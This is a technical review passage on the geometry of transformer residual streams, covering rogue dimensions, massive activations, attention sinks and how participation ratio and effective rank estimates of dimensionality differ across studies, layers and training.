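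Now suppose the large coordinate varies from token to token, with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The average cosine returns to zero, but the participation ratio of the centred data is 8.5. The average cosine therefore responds to a large shared offset, while a centred variance spectrum responds to large variation. Real rogue dimensions can have both a large offset and large variation. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

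### Centring, standardising and removing directions

Centring, which subtracts the average vector, is enough to fix the first version of the example. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no coordinate can dominate because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after standardising. The later layers, which had seemed to represent meaning poorly, then did about as well as the earlier ones.

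A third remedy is to remove the strongest principal directions, which also works when a dominant direction is a mixture of many coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested this on 19 sentence-embedding models. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the top ten directions raised the average correlation between cosines and the correct similarity labels from 0.324 to 0.417. It also eliminated 87% of the advantage other similarity measures had over cosine, whereas removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, which suggests those directions carried useful information.

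These results are good evidence that the weaker coordinates contain a lot of information about meaning. But the remedies can't show how many dimensions a model uses, because they change the spectrum. Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, whether or not any later layer uses it. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between coordinates, would make almost any model appear to use 100% of its width.

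### What rogue dimensions do

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that deleting rogue dimensions greatly damages the model's output, so these dimensions do more than distort similarity measures. In BERT, a normalisation step after each block multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both the scale and the bias were extreme in at least half the layers, and found two in the base version of BERT. They then set the scale and bias of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

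Deleting the two coordinates raised the loss on predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while deleting random pairs of other coordinates left it at 2.31. After fine-tuning (further training on one task), BERT judged with 84.1% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another, and deleting the two coordinates reduced this by 27.9 percentage points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues deleted them before fine-tuning, the final accuracy was only 1.4 points lower. The model evidently depended on these coordinates, but a short period of training was enough to compensate for their removal.

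Timkey and van Schijndel found that models depend less on these coordinates. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in a single late layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones with the largest effect, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The results are compatible, because the earlier experiment deleted a coordinate in every layer, which is a much larger intervention. In both experiments, zero is far from the usual value of a coordinate with a large mean, so the damage may come from losing a constant that later layers depend on rather than from losing information about the text.

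Rogue dimensions carry some information. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment and found that the size of these coordinates correlates with how common the token was in the training data. Deleting these dimensions made BERT predict common words too often and rare words too seldom. It also changed BERT's attention patterns. In the example they plotted, many heads normally attended from every position to the same few tokens, mostly punctuation and special markers, and this pattern disappeared after the deletion.

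Puccetti and colleagues found no such coordinates in a protein model and an audio model, and attributed the absence to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found two in a vision transformer, which has no word vocabulary, so word frequency is unlikely to be the whole cause. Deleting both reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

In some models, a single rogue dimension can be enough to predict the answer to a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then predicted each answer by applying a simple threshold to the coordinate with the highest variance. Compared with using the full vector, average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.7% in GPT-2 and from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT, although on one task BERT's fifth-largest outlier did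 almost as well as the full vector. This is weak evidence about how models store richer information, because a binary answer is only one bit and fine-tuning trains the model to make that bit easy to read. The results do show that removing rogue dimensions as noise can discard part of the computation.

Anisotropy can also occur without rogue dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, studied a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. In the six languages they tested, the average cosine similarity was between 0.24 and 0.27, but no coordinate contributed more than about 4% of it. In English BERT, the average was 0.34 and one coordinate contributed 38.5% of it.

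Kovaleva and colleagues did identify outliers in multilingual BERT, and deleting them raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92. They searched for extreme normalisation weights, whereas Rajaee and Pilehvar searched for extreme activations in the last layer. A coordinate can have an unusual weight and be important to the model without its activations being large enough to dominate cosine similarity.

### Massive activations

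Many larger models have individual activations that are far more extreme. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median in its layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations were in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They arose abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Other models also have them on commas or on words like "and" and "of".

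Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions, which are large on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that were consistently large across the text, and neither of the two coordinates with massive activations was among them.

The removal experiment distinguishes between the two explanations that the BERT results left open. Setting the massive values to zero where they first appeared, at most four numbers per text, raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting equally many ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. The model therefore needs these values, but they work like a fixed bias and give later layers almost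 no information about the particular text.

The bias affects attention. The weights that an attention head assigns to the current and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is useful to it. In many models, much of the weight then goes to the first token, which every later position can attend to. A token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appeared. A head typically copies very little from a sink token, so a head that attends mostly to one does almost nothing.

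### One large token and the spectrum of a prompt

Massive activations can also make a whole prompt appear nearly one-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this for a matrix *X* whose rows are the residual-stream vectors of one prompt, without subtracting the mean. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total that the squared projections of all the rows onto any single direction can reach. Choosing the direction of the first token gives *M* from that token, plus whatever the other tokens contribute in that direction. Therefore

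$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of *R* that lies along the first token's direction.

Suppose a prompt has 511 tokens of length 1 and a first token of length 100, all perpendicular to one another. Then *M* is 10,000, *R* is 511 and α is 0, so the first token's direction accounts for 10,000/10,511, or about 95%, of the total squared length, often called energy. The table shows how leaving out the first token changes the measures of dimension.

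| Measure, without centring | All 512 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.1 | 511 |
| Entropy rank on squared singular values | 1.6 | 511 |
| Effective rank on singular values | about 288 | 511 |

The other 511 vectors are identical in both columns. The first direction still holds 95% of the variance after subtracting the mean, because the large value belongs to one token and barely moves the average. The average cosine is zero with or without the first token, so it doesn't detect the problem either. A massive activation can therefore concentrate most of the variance in one direction even when the cosine test shows no anisotropy. A constant rogue dimension has the opposite effect, since it can raise the average cosine while leaving the centred spectrum almost unchanged.

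Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used this result to explain compression valleys, which are sharp drops in spectral entropy in a model's middle layers. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models from five families, and checked single prompts in models of up to 120 billion parameters. The entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared in the layers where the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Across models, the layer-to-layer changes in this length and in the entropy had a correlation of about −0.9. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grew to a length similar to the first token's, and the entropy recovered.

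To test the cause, the researchers removed the massive activation from Llama-3-8B by deleting what the first MLP block adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others. The entropy remained between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink dropped from at least 85% to zero. Some models needed the same deletion at several layers, because their massive activations build up in stages. In others, the deletion removed the compression but not the attention sinks, so massive activations are less closely linked to sinks than to the spectrum.

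The entropy after the removal is still far from its maximum, but it is unclear how far, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the values in bits but label the entropy as normalised in their plots. An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to an entropy rank of only 1.4, while 0.5 of the maximum would correspond to a rank of about 23 for a 512-token prompt. In either case, the massive activation accounts for the extreme collapse, but something else also makes the spectrum uneven. A shared mean, which these calculations do not subtract, may be part of the cause.

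They also proposed that middle layers use massive activations to compress information. Simple classifiers that read the activations did best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, which they attribute to this compression. The theorem does not support a claim this strong, because it also holds when all the other tokens keep their full variety, as in the example. The classifier results show that much useful information is still easy to read in the valley.

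### Where the large values come from

We need to explain both why these values are so large and why they sit on single coordinates. The second is odd because a transformer's design gives individual coordinates no special role, apart from a few details like the learned scales in normalisation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested several possible causes in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out normalisation and rounding errors, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm.

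Adam divides each parameter's updates by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so it treats the coordinates separately. If researchers rotated a network's parameters, trained it with plain gradient descent and then undid the rotation, they would get the same model as without the rotation, whereas Adam would give a different one. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, by Caples and Neuhaus, pursues this comparison. In a comment on it, Caples explained that plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so a model trained with it is extremely unlikely to align its features with the coordinates. He could not say how Adam produces the alignment.

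*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a training run that provides further support. The usual outliers did not form when another team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring coordinates.

The alignment matters for compressing models to low precision, but not for counting dimensions, because rotation leaves the variance spectrum unchanged. The length of the vectors reduces the measured dimension, and that length has other explanations.

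One explanation for massive activations is that attention heads need somewhere to put excess attention weight. Sun and colleagues trained models with an additional learned key and value in attention, independent of the text, which heads could use instead of the first token. Massive activations did not develop. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models include a simpler version that lets heads discard weight but has no learned value. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations in these models, and suspect that the models need them to supply the bias that a learned value would provide.

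Normalisation provides another reason for massive activations. Each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so a token's vector can become very long with little effect on what later blocks compute from its direction. During training, the gradient that flows back through the rescaling is inversely proportional to the vector's length. Gradients from the many later positions that attend to a sink token accumulate there, and a long vector limits their total. McClendon and colleagues credit this "gradient sink" explanation to earlier work in which weakening the gradients reduced massive activations while the attention sinks remained. In their own tests, deleting large coordinates one at a time changed the gradient by about the amount the inverse relation predicts. The gradient depended on the vector's overall length, to which the largest coordinate was only one contributor.

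This does not conflict with Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who ruled out normalisation as an explanation for the alignment with coordinates, not for the size of the values.

### How a massive activation forms

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations arise in one layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where the normalisation before the MLP block amplifies the first token more than the others and the MLP then enlarges it enormously. Later layers mostly carry the result forward unchanged, and its direction is almost the same for every input. Masking some of the dominant coordinates before attention slightly improved the model's performance, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on a broad knowledge test. The model therefore doesn't need the massive activation at full strength, although removing it entirely is disastrous.

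Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found, in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, that in each model they studied, a single fixed coordinate of the input to one MLP block controls whether a token develops massive activations. When that coordinate's value is extreme enough, the block's output approaches a quadratic function of the input that mixes a few columns of the block's second matrix. Those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

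Chance in training appears to determine which coordinates have massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, and found no overlap among the versions' three largest sink coordinates. In the version they followed most closely, these coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The size of the activations depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In their own small models, stronger decay gave earlier and lower peaks, and quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. With no decay, the largest activation did not peak during the run. A measured dimension that depends on massive activations may therefore vary with weight decay, which has no direct connection to how much information the stream carries.

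### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that attention is a cause of anisotropy. It finds anisotropy in models that read characters instead of words, in models for other types of data, and in untrained transformer layers. Word frequency could not be the main cause in an untrained layer, so that result challenges explanations based only on the training data. During training, the vectors that attention compares (queries and keys) drift along a shared direction, which makes their dot products larger and lets a head focus sharply on a few tokens.

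*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the larger Pythia models are isotropic. If the measurements are right, strong anisotropy is common but avoidable. The first paper's conclusion that anisotropy affects transformers "almost systematically" allows for such exceptions.

The Pythia result does not mean that those models have even spectra. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations at the first token, along with compression valleys, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The findings are compatible because only about one in 256 random pairs of tokens from a 512-token text includes the first token, too few to affect the average cosine much.

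### How much low dimension these effects explain

With Parupudi's measurements, we can check whether large coordinates alone can explain a low participation ratio. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, the ratio would be at least one divided by the largest coordinate's share of the variance. A ratio below this bound means that some strong directions are spread over several coordinates.

| Model | Width | Average cosine | Variance in the largest coordinate | Lowest possible ratio if uncorrelated | Measured participation ratio |
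|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 2.4 | about 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.466 | 3.2% | 31 | about 16 |
| BERT | 768 | 0.549 | 1.5% | 67 | about 50 |
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 0.445 | 0.5% | 200 | about 53 |

In GPT-2, two or three rogue coordinates could explain nearly the whole effect. The figure may also exaggerate their importance on ordinary tokens, because Parupudi averaged GPT-2's activations over each sentence. Any massive value left on the first token would enter that average, and would affect it more in short sentences than in long ones.

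The other three models are different. In multilingual BERT, the largest coordinate accounts for only 0.5% of the variance, yet the participation ratio is just 7% of the width. English BERT's ratio is almost the same, even though a single coordinate dominates its cosine similarities. Most of the concentration in these models must come from directions that mix many coordinates, so deleting a few outliers would not remove it. The vectors measured here represent whole sentences, which may vary in fewer ways than individual tokens do.

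Rogue dimensions and massive activations can therefore explain average cosines close to 1 and participation ratios of one or two, but they cannot explain every participation ratio that is a few per cent of the width. Spectra computed without sink tokens and outlier coordinates better describe the remaining variation.

On most tokens, these effects take up little of the room available for a second computation in the same forward pass. In the first worked example, the constant coordinate causes normalisation to shrink the other 767 coordinates to 81% of the strength they would otherwise have, but this weakens signals and interference equally. Sink tokens are an exception, because a value in the thousands makes everything else on the token tiny after normalisation. Later blocks could read very little from the remainder unless their weights amplified it.

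## Variance spectra: effective rank and participation ratio across layers

Published variance spectra of the residual stream differ widely, even after researchers remove the most extreme activations. The highest estimates of effective rank are about 90% of the width, while many participation ratios are a few per cent of it or less. Much of this gap comes from the choice of formula.

### Effective ranks near the full width

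The 90% estimate comes from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, by Wang and colleagues. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each of three points in a layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. They subtracted the mean and computed the effective rank from the singular values. Their main test case was the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B on SlimPajama, an English corpus drawn from web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. They repeated the attention output measurement five times with different tokens. The effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so sampling error is negligible.

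They also dropped every vector whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average, which should prevent most of the distortion from massive activations on first tokens. If a share *f* of the tokens have one enormous length and the rest have lengths near zero, the filter removes the enormous ones whenever *f* is below 1/26, and the first tokens of long documents are much rarer than that. But the filter doesn't remove rogue dimensions, because those are large on many tokens.

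The table gives the effective rank in each model's middle layer as a share of the width.

| Model | Width | Text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | SlimPajama | 61% | about 90% | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | SlimPajama | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | SlimPajama | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | SlimPajama | 57% | 77% | 86% |
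| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | Code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | SlimPajama | 44% | 58% | 39% |

The first four rows fit the claim that residual streams are close to full rank and attention outputs are not. In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. For code, the narrow range of the text may be the reason, and Wang and colleagues mention that the residual stream can have low rank on some narrow datasets. Narrow text can't explain the Qwen3-4B result, because they ran that model on the same broad corpus as Llama.

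An ordinary outlier can't explain the low effective rank either, because a single direction would have to hold about 99% of the variance to pull it from 90% of the model's width of 2,560 down to 39%. Either some very extreme vectors got through the filter, or this model spreads its activations much less evenly than the others. The 90% figure therefore describes several models well on broad text, but not transformers in general.

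### Why attention outputs are narrower

An attention block has enough outputs to fill the whole stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each producing 128 numbers, which makes 4,096 in total. The block joins these into one vector, *Z*, and multiplies it by a square matrix, *W*ᴼ, to get the output *O* that it adds to the stream. To find out where the narrowing happens, Wang and colleagues split the variance of the output along any unit direction *e* into two factors:

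$$\text{Var}(O e) = \text{Var}(Z \hat{v}) \cdot \lVert v \rVert^2, \qquad v = W^O e, \quad \hat{v} = v / \lVert v \rVert$$

A direction in the attention output *O* can be weak because the heads' combined output *Z* varies little along the matching direction, or because the output projection matrix shrinks it. Both happen, and the matrix compresses *Z* enough that *O* has a lower effective rank.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the heads write to overlapping subspaces. Two heads that each write to 128 dimensions cover 206 dimensions in total, rather than 256, if they share 50.

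The residual stream does not share this narrowness, because it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of many blocks. Even where one attention block writes to few directions, the MLP blocks write to nearly all directions. A second computation therefore could not assume that the directions attention doesn't write to are unused.

The same paper links low effective rank to the many "dead" features in sparse autoencoders, which never activate. For the attention output at layer 15 of Llama, 80% of 32,768 features were dead when the autoencoder used 32 at a time. Confining many of the features' starting directions to the 768 strongest directions of the data and changing the optimiser reduced the share of dead features in a million-feature autoencoder from 87% to below 1%.

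However, effective rank is only a rough guide to how many features will be dead. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost equal effective ranks (3,611 and 3,634), but 46% of the features were dead at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

### What the truncation test shows

A direction can have little variance and still matter to later layers, so Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They replaced the activations at one point with their projection onto the *k* strongest directions and ran the rest of the model. They compared the resulting loss, *L*ₖ, with the normal loss and with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

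$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_k}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the directions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. At a width of 4,096, these shares are about 1,600, 3,900 and 3,970 directions. By this test, only the weakest 127 or so directions of the residual stream are dispensable.

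The model's loss can still be noticeably higher after a 99% recovery. Setting the whole stream to zero halfway through the network destroys everything the model has computed about the text so far. If this raised the loss by 8 nats (units of natural-log loss), the missing 1% would be 0.08 nats, or about an 8% increase in perplexity. Removing one attention output does much less damage because the rest of the stream passes through intact. If that raised the loss by 0.1 nats, the missing 1% would be 0.001 nats.

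The same percentage is therefore a much looser standard for the residual stream than for the attention output, yet meeting it still took almost all of the stream's directions. A stricter standard would raise the figure above 96.9%.

However, two details of the procedure may have raised this figure. The strongest directions come from centred data, but the definition projects the original activations, so truncation may also delete part of the mean vector. Later layers could depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the text. The directions also come from a sample without extreme vectors. If the test truncated the first token's vector too, it might have removed part of a massive activation, which some models cannot work without. Neither detail would matter if the researchers restored the mean and did not truncate the first token's vector.

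The test also removes directions in order of variance, at one layer and without retraining. It shows that the weak directions matter as a group, but not that each one does. Slicing methods remove directions throughout a model, and they can choose them differently and let the remaining weights compensate.

### From 90% to 1%

The lower estimates from 2026 come from methods that differ from Wang and colleagues' in nearly every respect. Oskin computed participation ratios in small models trained from scratch, and Parupudi computed them on vectors for whole sentences. Eliasof (2026) examined one multiple-choice prompt at a time in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*. Tokui and colleagues also used single prompts, but very long ones, in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*.

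| Study | Model and width | Sample | Measure | Result for the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 | 10 million tokens, pooled | Effective rank on singular values | 88–89% of the width at layers 7, 15 and 23 |
| Oskin | 12-layer models, 768 | Centred activations at each layer | Participation ratio | About 10 in the middle, 70 or more at the last layer |
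| Parupudi | Mistral-7B, 4,096 | Sentence vectors | Participation ratio | About 16 |
| Eliasof | 14 models from four families | Tokens of one prompt, centred | Entropy rank on variances | Lowest at an interior layer |
| Tokui and colleagues | Models with 0.6 billion parameters | Tokens of one 32,000-token prompt | Effective rank of the average spectrum | Higher with wider attention heads, mainly in layers 7–19 |

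To see how much of the gap comes from the formula, we can construct a spectrum that matches Llama's, in which the variance of the *i*-th strongest direction is proportional to *i*^−0.75, for *i* from 1 to 4,096. This spectrum has an effective rank of 3,629, close to the measured values. Its smallest singular value is 4.4% of its largest, consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every singular value of Llama's stream exceeded 1% of the largest. The middle column below gives the other measures for this spectrum, and the last column gives them after we strengthen the first direction until it holds 30% of the variance.

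| Measure | Smooth spectrum | First direction holds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank on singular values | 3,629 (89%) | 3,531 (86%) |
| Entropy rank on variances | 1,634 (40%) | 353 (9%) |
| Participation ratio | 316 (8%) | 11 (0.3%) |

Changing the formula alone lowers the estimate from 89% of the width to 8%. Adding one strong direction lowers the participation ratio to 11, about as low as the ratios measured in trained models, but hardly affects the effective rank. All the singular values still exceed 1% of the largest. Many spectra have the same effective rank, so Llama's actual spectrum may look quite different, but a spectrum can have an effective rank near 90% of the width and a participation ratio below 1% of it.

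The participation ratio mostly describes the directions that hold most of the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, by Chun and colleagues, cites a finding that if the ratio is *k*, the *k* highest-variance directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance. The truncation test on Llama suggests that the remaining 20–30% can be important to a model.

Oskin's experiments also suggest that a model's participation ratio can change a great deal with little effect on performance. In his ordinary models, the layers before the answer forms had about 25 effective dimensions. An extra training penalty that pushed every layer towards the final prediction reduced this to 14. Although the penalised models computed their answers in a strange way, through huge attention and MLP contributions that nearly cancelled out, their perplexity and scores on two language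 benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled the dimension to about 50, again with normal performance.

Estimates from single prompts are lower still, because a single prompt lacks most of the variation between topics found in a pooled corpus. The number of tokens also limits the rank. A 200-token prompt can span at most 200 of 4,096 dimensions, or about 5%, so expressing its rank as a share of the width can be misleading.

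### Correcting for small samples

For the participation ratio, the effect of sample size has a simple form. Suppose the centred vectors all have the same squared length, *T*. The sum of squared variances, which is the denominator of the participation ratio, equals the average squared dot product of two independently drawn vectors. The ratio is therefore *T*² divided by that average. When researchers estimate it from *n* vectors, the usual formula averages over all *n*² pairs, including the *n* pairs that match a vector with itself. Each of those contributes the full *T*², which makes the denominator too large:

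$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Chun and colleagues derive a version with a third term for brain recordings, where researchers observe only some of the neurons. In a language model, researchers can read all the coordinates, so only the number of inputs matters. Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out pairs that match a vector with itself and similar overlaps that arise from subtracting the mean. It therefore needs at least four vectors. A small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio of two estimated quantities.

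The correction was tested on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula greatly underestimated the dimension, while the corrected estimate stayed close to its value for the full set.

The size of the bias depends on the true ratio. If it is 316, as in the smooth spectrum above, 48 sentences would give about 42 and 483 would give about 191. If it is 10, the same samples would give 8.3 and 9.8. A small sample can therefore make a high participation ratio look much lower, but sample size can't explain a ratio as low as ten when the sample contains thousands of tokens. The bias is worse when the vectors differ greatly in length, because the squared dot product of a vector with itself grows with the fourth power of its length. A massive activation in a short prompt can dominate the result.

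### How the spectrum changes with depth

Studies disagree about how effective dimensionality changes across layers, as well as how high it is. Wang and colleagues found almost no change between layers 7 and 23 of Llama-3.1-8B. In Oskin's models, the participation ratio fell to about ten in the middle layers and then rose sharply towards the output. Chun and colleagues found that the ratio in Llama 3 rose towards the middle layers and then fell.

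Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tokens. Chun and colleagues used only the final token of each sentence, so their spectrum reflects differences between sentences and excludes the first token, where massive activations usually occur. Eliasof's spectrum reflects differences between the tokens of a single prompt, including the first.

Eliasof tested 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In all 14, the rank fell to a minimum at an interior layer and then recovered. The minimum can come early. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was at about 11% of the network's depth, while the accuracy of answers read from intermediate layers peaked at 74%. Rewording the prompts or reordering the options hardly changed the profile.

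Massive activations probably cause at least part of this minimum, since centring does not remove their effect on a prompt's spectrum. Eliasof reports that vector lengths affect the size of the rank more than the location of its minimum, so how low the rank falls is less reliable evidence of compression than where it is lowest.

He also tested whether the weak directions at the minimum matter. He kept only the strongest 25% or 50% of the patterns across token positions and measured how the final layer represented the relations between answer options. Removing the rest near the minimum disrupted those relations more than removing it three layers earlier or later. This suggests that even the layer with the lowest rank carries useful information outside its strongest directions.

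The procedure also deletes the average vector over all tokens, because every pattern it keeps comes from centred data and is therefore orthogonal to a constant. Losing that average may cause some of the damage.

Where the stream's rank was lowest, attention raised it and the MLP block lowered it in all six settings that Eliasof examined. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs have lower rank than MLP outputs. The two results are compatible because the rank of a block's output does not determine how adding that output changes the stream's rank.

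A stream with variances of 9 and 1 in two directions has a participation ratio of 1.22. If an attention block writes only to the weaker direction and raises its variance to 4, the ratio rises to 1.74, even though the block's output has rank one. If an MLP block writes to both directions but mostly strengthens the first, giving variances of 25 and 2, the ratio falls to 1.16. An MLP block that creates a massive activation lowers the ratio in the same way, but to an extreme degree.

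### How the spectrum changes during training

A network's effective rank before training depends on its architecture. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured effective ranks in untrained networks, including that of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input affect the output. In a plain stack of layers, this rank falls with depth because multiplying by another matrix can only reduce it. The standard MLP block, which expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it again, preserves the rank of its own contribution. The rank of the full input–output Jacobian predicted which networks could learn to classify images. A low initial rank can therefore prevent learning, but we can't infer from this result what rank a trained language model will reach.

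In Pythia checkpoints from throughout training, Eliasof found that the profile of single-prompt ranks was nearly flat at the start and that the dip in the middle layers developed later. The dip therefore results from training, not from the architecture alone. He found the same profile in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this fine-tuning does not remove the dip.

A training curve from Pythia is weak evidence about other model families, which may develop differently. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured how quickly the stream's contents become dissimilar from one layer to the next. This measure also depends on how much each layer changes the representation, so it is not a count of dimensions. In OLMo-2, the pattern appeared early and stayed stable through five trillion tokens of training, while in Pythia-1.4B the measure decreased.

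The number and width of attention heads also affect effective rank. Tokui and colleagues trained models with the same width and number of parameters but divided their main attention layers into 16 narrow heads, eight medium ones or four wide ones. After training on 100 billion tokens, models with wider heads generally had higher effective ranks in the middle of the network. The difference remained after further training on long texts, even when they froze the attention matrices during that stage.

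The models had similar losses at the end of the first stage, but those with wider heads were later better at finding information in long texts, averaging 41 points out of 100 with four heads and 31 with 16. It isn't clear that the higher rank caused the improvement. Still, models of equal width and similar loss can differ in effective rank, so the language they learn does not determine the rank by itself.

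Failed training runs can also have participation ratios that are too low or too high. Oskin trained nine models that differed only in their random seed, and four were unusable. One of these had participation ratios between one and five in its early layers, while another exceeded 130 in its middle layers, far above the successful models, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean that a model makes better use of its width.

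### A control with a known dimension

Nobody knows how many dimensions a language model needs to predict text. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small four-layer transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate this number. The sequences came from simulated agents that passed symbols around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent had a hidden state that affected what it sent next. To predict the next symbols as well as possible, an observer has to track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far.

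In one version, each agent had three hidden states and three possible symbols, which makes nine combinations. Nine probabilities that add up to one have eight degrees of freedom. Three agents therefore require 24 dimensions if the network tracks them separately, or 9³ − 1 = 728 if it stores a probability for every joint combination.

The researchers trained networks of width 60, 120 and 240 on this task and examined the residual stream after the last layer. They defined effective rank as the number of principal components needed to capture 80% or 95% of the variance. The 80% count was five at every width, and the 95% count also stayed about the same.

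Ehrlich and colleagues changed the task by varying the number of agents from two to five. With three or more agents, the component counts differed by at most one from the counts for ideal belief states stored separately. Storing all the combinations jointly would have taken 19, 52 and 124 components for three, four and five agents at the 95% level.

In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions raised the dimension of the ideal belief state from 8 to about 22, because the agents could no longer be tracked separately. The average number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance rose from 16 to 27.

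These counts change with the task, but they can be far below or above the number of dimensions it requires, which is known in these experiments. One count is five rather than 24 because belief states vary much more in some directions than in others. In the experiment with visible actions, the count is 16 principal components, twice the eight dimensions of the ideal belief state.

One layer's spectrum can also miss part of what a network represents. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a network on a different artificial process and could recover the full belief state only by combining the activations from all the layers.

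Whether a network learns a compact representation depends on what it has to predict. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, gave small networks a position on a line and a move, and trained them to predict the new position. The networks learned to predict short moves without arranging the positions in order. When the longest moves covered a large enough share of the line, the participation ratio dropped and the activations formed an ordered curve.

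The line was the same in both cases, so the measured dimension depended on the range of predictions as well as the structure of the environment. Training also pushed deeper networks towards lower-rank solutions, even when other solutions were equally accurate. A low measured rank may therefore reflect this bias in training rather than the minimum rank the task requires.

The telephone experiment shows that a transformer can leave extra width largely unused when its task needs few dimensions. The small networks had 24 quantities to track and at least 60 dimensions, so they did not need superposition. The experiment is much less informative about large language models, which may have far more features than dimensions. Ehrlich and colleagues note that ranks based on variance cannot count features in superposition.

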